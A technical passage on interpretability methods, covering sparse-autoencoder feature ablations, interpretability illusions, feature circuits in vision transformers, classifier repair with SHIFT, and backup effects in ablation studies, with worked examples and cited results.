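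The error-preserving edit measures the effect of what the dictionary attributes to a feature, which can be smaller than the effect of the property itself. In $2d_1$, for example, the true strength of feature 1 is 2, but the encoder misses a quarter of it. That quarter is in the error, which the edit leaves unchanged.

Dropping the error can make a real model perform much worse. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAEs for the outputs of its six layers explained 85 to 96 per cent of the variance, but replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, even with no features edited.

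An edited activation may be unrealistic even if the edit keeps the reconstruction error. Few aeroplane pictures lack a sky, so removing the sky feature from an aeroplane activation may produce one unlike any that the later layers received in training. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several controls, including edits of the same size along other directions, replacement values that occur naturally, and measurements of outputs that the edit shouldn't affect.

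### An edit that works by an unused route

As an earlier example with three numbers showed, an edit can have exactly the intended effect and still work by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such edits in two language models. The longer version of their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), contains a similar example, a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers and returns $x$:

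$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first hidden number varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second could change the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Copying the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the hidden activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, but only because the dormant number $h_2$ changed, while $h_3$ is still 1.

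Ablation is equally misleading here. Removing the component of $(1, 0, 1)$ along the same direction leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and lowers the output from 1 to 0, which wrongly suggests that the network depended on this direction before the ablation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, visit a shop and John then hands something to the other person. The model correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work had found that the model detects whether the repeated name came first or second, and uses this to attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for a single direction that carried this information about order, optimising it so that copying it between sentences changed the answer as much as possible.

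They searched the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer. The residual stream is the running vector to which every attention and MLP operation adds its output. The scores below measure how much copying reduced the correct name's logit lead over the other name's. At 100 per cent the lead is gone, and above that the other name is ahead on average.

| What they copied | MLP | Residual stream |
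|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The whole MLP activation includes everything the MLP carries about the order of the names, yet copying it slightly increased the correct name's lead. The MLP therefore doesn't seem to supply the signal in normal runs, even though an edit along one direction inside it has a substantial effect. A search could still find a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, so an optimised edit can evidently succeed in a component that has learned nothing.

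The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because all information from earlier layers must pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they think such directions reflect how a network represents information across several units. They also regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, since the direction reversed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases.

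Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail the test. In the three-number network, the third unit carries the signal. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a relevant part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Copying only the relevant part from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 in their calculation, so the unit loses 80 per cent of its effect.

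This calculation depends on leaving the relevant part at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss, giving a hidden activation of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction then passes the test too, because its rescaled relevant part is the same vector. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, though not for the reason Wu and colleagues give. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs instead of one, so two directions there needn't have the same relevant part.

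Both papers accept that the roles of directions in the small network depend partly on how the network is described, since rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix units from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an explanation may mix units in this way.

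Features from an ordinary SAE are less prone to this problem than an optimised direction, because SAE training doesn't use the classifier's output. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and keeps the one whose edit works is also using that output to choose a feature, and needs to run the same checks.

### One token, several dictionaries

A feature's measured effect can also depend on who trained the dictionary. A July 2026 study by Cho and colleagues examined single-token features in three families of public SAEs: GemmaScope, LlamaScope and a set of BatchTopK SAEs. Single-token features make a good test because researchers can match them by token across dictionaries.

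They removed one single-token feature at a time with an error-preserving edit and recorded the change in the model's logit for that feature's token. They compared this change with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. Removing the single-token feature lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one family of SAEs.

Removing a feature often lowered the logit only slightly. The average drop was 0.063 for ordinary-noun features, which made up about half of the total, and 0.522 for digit features. Some drop is also expected because the study selected features whose directions closely matched the model's token vectors. Gemma models use the same vectors to score the next token, so subtracting such a direction tends to lower that token's score directly. Cho and colleagues checked this with control features that matched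 token vectors equally well, and the effect was still significant in eight of nine cases.

The table gives the results for each dictionary. The last column shows the share of features whose removal left the token close to its previous rank among the layer's possible next tokens (no more than twice that rank, with some allowance near the top).

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Token keeps its place |
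|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The contrast is clearest on Gemma-3-1B, where single-token features from GemmaScope are necessary in about a third of the layers and those from BatchTopK SAEs in nearly three quarters. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. One dictionary may put most of the information about a token into one feature, while another spreads it over several features and the reconstruction error.

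The abstract stresses a different contrast, in which LlamaScope features are redundant while features from the other two families are not. It describes this as a comparison on the same base model, but LlamaScope appears only with the Llama and DeepSeek models, and the other two families appear with neither. The difference in redundancy could therefore come from the models.

Cho and colleagues also compared features for the same token on the two smaller Gemma models. Across 627 pairs, removing the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers more than removing the GemmaScope one. GemmaScope SAEs use JumpReLU, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK ones when the researchers varied only the activation function. The cause could be the training data, the dictionary's size or other details of training. A finding that the model depends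 on a feature should therefore name the SAE, and anyone who switches to another dictionary has to repeat the test.

### Circuits made of features

Evidence about a pathway has to cover several features and the links between them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues built circuits of linked features for three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from pictures without labels), and a model trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at every layer. The nodes of their graph are each layer's dictionary features, averaged over all patches of the picture, plus one node per layer for the reconstruction error.

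They estimate the importance of the link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the logit of the chosen class minus the average logit, and $u'$ is the median strength of $u$ over the dataset. If $u$ is 3 above its median, raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.5, and raising $d$ by 1 raises $m$ by 0.2, the link scores $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$.

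The search for a circuit starts at the last layer with the $k$ features that matter most for the class. It then moves back one layer at a time, adding the $k$ features in each layer with the strongest links to those already chosen.

For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, with $k = 3$, the features in layers 0 to 5 mostly respond to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. However, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes in its appendix that the error term seems to contribute substantially between layers 8 and 9. Colour and shape seem to combine at this step, so an important part of the explanation depends on the error term, which the dictionary doesn't describe.

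Three scores measure the quality of a circuit $C$ within the full graph $G$:

- Faithfulness is the share of the output that the circuit reproduces when everything outside it has its median value. With $m(\emptyset)$ for the output when every node has its median value, the formula is $\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$. If the full model gives 12, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 11.4, faithfulness is 94 per cent.
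- Completeness is the same share for the rest of the graph after removing the circuit. Lower is better, so Kim and colleagues report 1 minus completeness.
- Causality is the average proportion by which the chosen features in later layers weaken when the researchers remove the chosen features from an earlier layer.

Kim and colleagues calculated these scores on 1,500 pictures. For the vision transformer trained with labels, the results were:

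| Circuit | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |
| Neurons, same search | 61.4% | 94.2% | Not measured |
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |

Each score summarises circuits of many sizes, from none of the features to all of them, so the 94.1 per cent is not the score of a small circuit like the one for the apple. Random circuits score fairly well partly because the largest ones contain most of the features. The comparison between rows is more informative, and is good evidence that dictionary features give more compact circuits than neurons do. The feature circuits for DINOv2 and CLIP had lower faithfulness scores, 85.1 and 82.3 per cent, but still scored far higher than the neuron circuits.

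The gap between 94.1 and 54.5 per cent arises because faithfulness tests whether a set of features is enough to produce the output, while causality tests the links between them. Suppose a later feature is the sum of $u$, which is in the circuit, and $w$, which isn't. Both are 1 on this picture, but $w$ is 1 on nearly every picture and $u$ is usually 0. Leaving $w$ at its median changes nothing, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing $u$ only halves the later feature, so causality is 50 per cent. This lower score doesn't indicate a fault in the circuit, because the feature it leaves out is nearly constant across pictures.

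A similar gap would appear if the circuit omitted a route that the classifier has available. Suppose the later feature equals the larger of $u$ and $w$, and both are 1 on this picture but usually 0. A circuit containing only $u$ is again perfectly faithful, but removing $u$ from the classifier has no effect on the later feature because $w$ keeps it at 1. The published averages don't distinguish these cases, so high faithfulness doesn't confirm the individual links.

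A method can also do relatively well on causality but poorly on faithfulness. Cross-Layer Attribution, a rival method, chooses units by their influence on the next layers, without regard to the final logit. When Kim and colleagues reimplemented it, its circuits scored 57.2 per cent for causality, slightly above those from their own method, but only 56.3 per cent for faithfulness.

Even a perfect score on all three measures would leave part of the computation unexplained. The links summarise the combined influence of attention and the MLPs without showing what either does, and averaging over patches discards where in the picture each feature was active.

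Marks and colleagues include attention and the MLPs as separate nodes in their circuits for Pythia-70M. One circuit is for choosing "do" or "does" after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. In a second route, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause carry this information to the end of the clause.

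Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But these nodes include reconstruction errors, and removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand has a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

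### Repairing a classifier

Circuits can also help people find and remove cues that a classifier shouldn't use. For example, ImageNet pictures of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the vision transformer's circuit for such a picture includes a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues examined seven classes with known spurious cues, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. For each class, they found the spurious feature in the circuit of a single picture and ablated it.

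The measure of success is the probability that the classifier ranks a picture containing the class above one containing only the spurious cue. It rose from 0.854 to 0.904, so about a third fewer rankings were wrong. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training pictures of a class, reached 0.917.

Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848, but this doesn't rule out a substantial loss within the seven classes. Those classes account for only 350 of the 50,000 validation pictures, and a fall of 0.001 corresponds to about 50 pictures. The comparison also lacks a control that removes other features of similar strength.

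Marks and colleagues tested their repair method, SHIFT, under harder conditions. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so no one could tell from the labels whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

They found a circuit of 67 features, read the texts and tokens associated with each, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Many of these concerned gendered language. They then ablated all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

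| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

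The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After the repair it mostly followed profession, although nobody had given it an example that separated the two. General damage can't explain this, because it would have lowered accuracy on both gender and profession. People who chose features by reading them also did as well overall as a procedure that chose features using the balanced data. This is a good test of the labels, since the readers had to choose before they knew the result. Marks and colleagues couldn't do the same with neurons, because almost none were interpretable.

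A successful repair of this kind shows that the classifier's dependence on gender ran largely through the 55 directions, or at least that removing them disrupted it. The repair supports the labels as a group, but it could succeed even if a few of the 55 were mislabelled. It doesn't test the links in the circuit, because SHIFT uses only the list of features. It also doesn't show that the features are the model's own variables, since removing several directions that together span the gender information would work equally well even if none of them matched a variable.

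The repair also can't guarantee that gender doesn't affect the classifier's answers in some other way. After SHIFT, the answers matched gender 54.0 per cent of the time on the balanced data, where chance is 50 per cent. Someone who needs to rule out any influence of gender would have to change the gendered words in the biographies and check whether the answers change.

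## Why removing an input and removing a feature give different results

Changing the gendered words in a biography and ablating the gender features are both interventions on the same classifier, but they needn't have the same effect. Network A, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and returns the larger of two non-negative numbers, is small enough to show why. These are the results at $(1, 1)$:

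| Edit | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set input $x_1$ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set the first unit to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $x_1$ to 0 and hold the second unit at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit only copies $x_1$, but $x_1$ also feeds into the second unit. Setting $x_1$ to 0 therefore raises the second unit from 0 to 1, which exactly offsets the loss of the first. Ablating the first unit leaves the second at 0, because the second unit still receives the original inputs. In the last row, we set $x_1$ to 0 but hold the second unit at 0, and the output is the same as under ablation. This confirms that the change in the second unit accounts for the whole difference.

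Both results are correct. The input edit shows what the network returns for $(0, 1)$, and the ablation shows how much of the output for $(1, 1)$ passes through the first unit.

The same thing can happen in any classifier with a dictionary. Editing an input changes the whole activation at a layer, from $a$ to $a'$. If $z_j$ and $z'_j$ are the strengths of feature $j$ before and after the edit, $d_j$ is its direction, and $e$ and $e'$ are the reconstruction errors, then

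$$a' - a = \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)\,d_j + (e' - e).$$

Ablating feature $k$ while keeping the error only subtracts $z_k d_k$ from the activation. Removing an input is guaranteed to give the same result only if it removes feature $k$ completely and its other changes to the activation do not affect the later layers' output.

A different scoring rule can produce a disagreement even when the units are the same. At $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, the scores are:

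| Units | Removing one unit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| First and second hidden units | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The inputs behave like the two words in an earlier example, where either word was enough to produce the full logit. Ablation and Shapley values give the same scores for the hidden units because the output is their sum. Comparing an ablation score of 1 for the first hidden unit with a Shapley value of 0.5 for $x_1$ changes both what is being scored and the scoring rule.

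### An aircraft classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) made both kinds of edit to one image classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny that Sharma fine-tuned to sort photographs into 70 aircraft families. It classifies 92.2 per cent of the test photographs correctly. Its last stage before the classification head turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of 768-number vectors, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these vectors.

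Sharma ranked the features by their average strength on the 50 patches that activated them most, inspected the top 100, and chose eight by hand. These eight respond mainly to recognisable parts such as landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, though none responds to only one part.

Sharma tested each feature on the 50 patches where it was strongest. The input edits blurred either the patch itself or the 3 by 3 region around it. The feature edits set the feature's strength to zero, either at that patch or across the whole grid. As controls, Sharma blurred random regions of the same pictures and removed random features.

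| Edit | Fall in true-class logit | Fall in random control | Predictions changed | Changed in random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 by 3 region | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at one patch | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring the region lowered the logit about 46 times as much as removing the feature everywhere. The two edits also ranked the features differently. For the feature for flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism, blurring lowered the logit more than for any other feature (by 5.846, with 54 per cent of predictions changed), while removal lowered it the least (by 0.012). Across the eight features, the rank correlation between the two effects is about −0.07, although eight is too few for a firm conclusion.

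The controls are weaker than they look. A random region can fall on sky, and because it can extend past the edge of the picture, it covers about 7.4 of the 49 grid cells on average, compared with 9 for a full region. A feature chosen at random from the 8,192 may well be inactive on the picture, in which case removing it does nothing. The 400 test cases also aren't independent. The test set has about 14 pictures per family on average, so the 49 patches that show one type of biplane, the DH-82, probably come from far fewer than 49 pictures.

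### Where the effect of the blur went

Sharma suggests that the classifier relies on evidence spread over many features and places, so no single feature decides the answer. The architecture allows a sharper test of this than the paper makes. After the layer where Sharma removed the features, a standard ConvNeXt only averages the 49 vectors, rescales the result and applies one linear layer. Apart from the rescaling, the logit for class $y$ is therefore a sum:

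$$f_y \approx \text{constant} + \sum_j (w_y \cdot d_j)\,\bar z_j + w_y \cdot \bar e.$$

Here $w_y$ holds the linear layer's weights for the class, $\bar z_j$ is the average strength of feature $j$ over the grid, and $\bar e$ is the average reconstruction error.

A blur can't lower a feature's strength below zero, so the most it can do through the chosen feature is remove it everywhere, which has an average effect of 0.098. That is at most about 2 per cent of the blur's total effect of 4.503, with some allowance for the rescaling. The rest must have come from other features or from the reconstruction error, and it accounts for most of the gap between the two edits. Blurring almost certainly disturbs many features at once.

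Removing a feature everywhere had 14 times the effect of removing it only at its strongest patch. No other patch can contribute more than the strongest one, so a typical feature must be active on at least about 14 of the 49 patches. A "landing gear" feature that is active on over a quarter of the grid is not a narrow landing gear detector.

We don't know whether the other features had been supporting the true class before the blur. If features that together added 4.5 to the logit became inactive, the evidence was distributed, as Sharma proposes. Or the blur might have activated features that lower that logit, such as ones for out-of-focus backgrounds. To find out, we could encode both pictures and multiply each feature's change in average strength by $w_y \cdot d_j$. The paper doesn't report this breakdown, though it requires only the classifier, the SAE and the blurred pictures.

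Part of the fall in the logit may occur because blurred pictures are unusual. Blurring random regions lowered the logit by 1.074, about a quarter as much as blurring the chosen regions did. But the random regions may cover less of the aircraft than the chosen ones, so this may not be a fair estimate of the effect of blurring itself. A better control would blur other parts of the aircraft, or replace the chosen region with the same part of another aircraft of the same family.

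The effects may also be small because the SAE has split one property over several features. Two of the eight chosen features respond to cabin windows, one on business jets and the other on airliners, and two respond to rear landing gear, one only on the Boeing 737 and the other only on the Dash 8. The dictionary evidently divides parts by type of aircraft. But this kind of splitting can't by itself explain the small effects, because the Dash 8 feature can't substitute for the 737 feature if it is inactive on pictures of a 737. Splitting could explain them only if several landing gear features are active on the same picture.

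*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) describes a way to test for splitting. Li takes a feature from one SAE and searches a second SAE for up to eight features whose combined contribution to the layer is closest to that of the original feature. Li then removes the whole set and compares the effect with that of removing the original feature. For the aircraft classifier, we could start from the landing gear feature of a much smaller dictionary and count how many of Sharma's 8,192 features are needed to reproduce it.

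The choice of a single SAE matters here too. When Li removed a feature and its closest match from an SAE trained with a different random seed, the second change in the output nearly reproduced the first for only 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. ("Nearly" means that the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first.)

### How sparse the aircraft code is

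If hundreds of features are active on every patch, removing any one of them will change the logit very little, regardless of how the classifier works. If 100 features contributed equally to a logit of 10, removing one would lower it by 0.1, which is about what Sharma found. The paper doesn't give the number of active features, but it contains two hints that the code may not be very sparse.

One possible factor is the training penalty. Sharma averages the squared error over 768 numbers and the penalty over 8,192 features, with a weight of 0.01. In the summed form this report uses for SAEs, the weight is $0.01 \times 768 / 8192$, or about 0.0009. If the directions have length 1, a penalty this size switches off an isolated feature only when its strength is below about 0.0005. The chosen features were far stronger. Blurring lowered them by an average of 1.578 at their strongest patches, so their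 average strength there must have been at least 1.578.

The other hint is that the reconstruction explains 99.78 per cent of the variance. Results from other image models suggest that such accuracy takes many active features. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), an SAE on the first layer of CLIP explained 89.2 per cent of the variance with 57 active features per patch, and one with a smaller penalty explained 98.7 per cent with 598. Li's SAEs for a middle layer of DINOv2 had 552 active features and still left 10.5 per cent unexplained.

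Neither comparison is a close match. The final layer of a classifier that only has to separate 70 families may be much simpler than a layer of a general image model, and then a few features could reconstruct it well. Counting the active features would show whether Sharma's result is mostly about the dictionary, as it would be with hundreds active, or gives better support to the idea that the classifier spreads its evidence out, as it would with ten or so.

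Even in a sparse code, the eight features might not be the ones that matter most, since Sharma chose them by their strength and appearance. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that features chosen by their estimated effect on the output had larger ablation effects than features chosen by correlation with behaviour. The region may also be a poor guide to what causes the feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that, in CLIP, the patches where a feature is most active do not always cause its activity. In the aircraft classifier, blurring the strongest patch alone lowered the feature there by 0.310, a fifth of the fall from blurring the whole region, so most of what drives the feature seems to lie outside that patch.

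### What carries over to Shapley values

Sharma blurred regions and didn't compute Shapley values. Blurring a region applies the removal rule, with the region as the unit and a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline. The resulting fall in the logit is only one of the terms that the region's Shapley value would average. The other terms are the changes in the logit when the region is restored to pictures in which some or all of the rest is blurred.

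The figure of 4.503 therefore can't be used as the Shapley value, and we can't predict whether the Shapley value would be larger or smaller. If the tail alone were enough to identify an aircraft, blurring only the landing gear would have little effect, but the landing gear's Shapley value would also count the effect of blurring it when the tail was blurred too. If the classifier needed both parts, the removal rule would attribute the full loss to each, while Shapley values would divide it between them.

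The same mechanism applies to Shapley values. Each term compares two runs of the whole network on different pictures, so it includes every feature that the difference between the pictures affects. A region's Shapley value could therefore be large even if removing any one feature does almost nothing. The concern about unusual pictures also applies, and is more serious here, because most of the picture is blurred in many of the terms.

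### When one feature is enough

Some classifiers do fail when researchers suppress a single feature. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained an SAE on the last layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten classes. Suppressing the dominant feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other classes almost unaffected.

Flovik's edit multiplies each weight of the final layer by $\max(0, 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$ rather than setting a feature to zero. Here $c_j$ is the $j$-th component of the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is an adjustable strength. A large $\alpha$ zeroes the weights for every component where the direction is sizeable, which also removes any other information carried there. As $\alpha$ rose, accuracy on churches stayed stable and then dropped sharply. Flovik also picked the strongest feature for each of ten very different classes, whereas Sharma picked varied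 features for 70 similar ones. The studies differ in so many ways that their contrasting results don't show that the two networks store evidence differently.

Flovik also used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to draw a heatmap of the regions that raise a class's score. For a picture containing both a church and a golf ball, the heatmap for "church" centred on the tower. The SAE had a tower feature, but suppressing it barely affected accuracy on churches and lowered accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that churches have other cues, such as stained glass, while some old column-shaped pumps have few other cues. This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison is also loose, because the heatmap is for one unusual picture and the accuracy is an average over a class.

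Removing groups of features gives a clearer result. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 features on a late layer of CLIP. For each ImageNet class, they removed increasing numbers of the features that were most often active. Accuracy fell steadily, whereas removing the same number of random features made little difference until the number was large. CLIP's recognition of a class therefore depends on a small part of the dictionary, but on more than one feature. The random control has the same weakness as Sharma's, since many random features would have been inactive anyway.

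Counting only changed predictions can hide partial contributions. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied attention heads that push vision-language models towards answers based on prior knowledge and away from what a picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 of these heads together changed some of the answers, and for 85.5 per cent of those, removing any single head left the answer unchanged. Removing one head still lowered the favoured answer's logit lead by 0.2 to 1.7. In PaliGemma 3B, a single head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect, so how widely evidence is spread across heads has to be measured separately for each model.

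### Backup and redundancy

In network A at $(1, 1)$, removing an input has less effect than removing a unit, the reverse of the aircraft result. The second unit acts as a backup when $x_1$ is removed. No such backup could have hidden a feature's effect in the aircraft classifier, because no units came after the feature. In a deeper network, units after an ablation can change their outputs in response to it.

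*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two ways that removing one unit at a time can miss a cause. In overdetermination, two causes are active and either is enough, so removing one changes nothing and a one-at-a-time search finds neither. This happens with the two inputs of network A at $(1, 1)$. In preemption, one cause keeps the other inactive, so the search finds the first but misses the second until the first is removed. Mueller recommends removing units in combination and switching on units that are normally off. Shapley values similarly involve removing inputs in combination. At $(1, 1)$, all of an input's credit comes from the order in which we add it first, while the other input is still at its baseline.

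Mueller also notes that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect on its own. The aircraft classifier's head sums its features in this way. Removing a group of them should therefore lower the logit by about as much as the drops from removing each one alone, added together. A group test would measure how the evidence is distributed without revealing any hidden backup.

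Researchers have documented backup mainly in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for individual heads across ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with "Mary", not "John". Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name changed the logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times the damage expected from their individual effects.

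Gong and colleagues look for backups to the three main heads by measuring the effect of removing each other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main three. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method detects backups for particular heads rather than a general reaction to damage.

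Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" units already counteract other units in the intact model, rather than becoming active only when those units are removed. Suppose one unit adds 5 to a logit and a later unit subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first unit adds, for a net contribution of 3. Removing the first unit also brings the second unit's contribution to zero, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. Someone who compares the two runs may conclude that the second unit started compensating after the removal, because its contribution rises from −2 to 0, but it follows the same rule in both runs.

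They tested this by changing a unit's signal in steps instead of deleting it. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for a neutral value and −1 for the value on a matching example with the opposite answer, their claim is that a later unit $r$ contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the unit opposes the signal. In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at values halfway between them fairly well.

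This is good evidence that some apparent backup is steady opposition, but it comes mostly from one task. On the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted a line, so some units may really switch on. Network A can show either pattern. Starting from $(1, 1)$, the second unit rises in proportion as $x_1$ falls to 0, but starting from $(3, 1)$, it stays at 0 until $x_1$ drops below 1.

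Image classifiers also show strong group effects. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks from three sizes of an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers. Removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average. Removing every block of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing those blocks one at a time. Large disturbances can have a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects even when they carry no information, so the study also applied scrambled changes of the same size to the same blocks. Applied together, these lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their separate losses. The blocks therefore overlap somewhat in function, and testing them one at a time greatly understates their combined contribution.

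### Tests for each source of disagreement

When an input score and a feature score disagree, a few further runs of the classifier can usually identify the cause.

| Source | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Encode the original and edited examples and list the features that change | Many features change besides the ablated one |
| Scoring rule | Apply both rules to the same units | The scores differ although the units are the same |
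| Baseline | Repeat each edit with other replacement values | The scores or their order change |
| Size of the change | Make a scrambled change of the same size at the same layer | The scrambled change does as much damage |
| Backup | Repeat the removal while holding the suspected backups at their original values | The effect grows |
| Reconstruction error | Replace the activation with its reconstruction and remove nothing | The output changes anyway |

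We can extend the test for the unit by copying the features' new strengths from the edited example into a run on the original, one group at a time, until the outputs match. In network A at $(1, 1)$, copying only the first unit's new value gives 0, and copying both units' values gives the edited example's output of 1. The number of features needed measures how much the input edit differs from ablating one feature.

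Changing the baseline often changes the size of the edit too. Suppose a unit's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Replacing the 4 with the value from the false statement changes it by 2, replacing it with the average of the two changes it by 1, and setting it to zero changes it by 4. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the strength of these standard ablations varies from example to example, and that the data determine it, not the experimenter. Mueller notes that zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature that is usually inactive. It is less natural for the aircraft features if each is active on at least a quarter of the grid.

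Kousar and Zia show why the size of the change needs its own control. For every block they removed, they also tested the change caused by its removal with the numbers shuffled, which keeps the change's length but destroys its content. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes did almost the same damage on average. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real changes did up to 4.2 percentage points more damage. A block's ablation score can therefore reflect how fragile the network is at that point more than what the block computes. For the aircraft classifier, one could shuffle the change that a blur makes to the 768 numbers and compare how far the logit falls under the real and shuffled changes.

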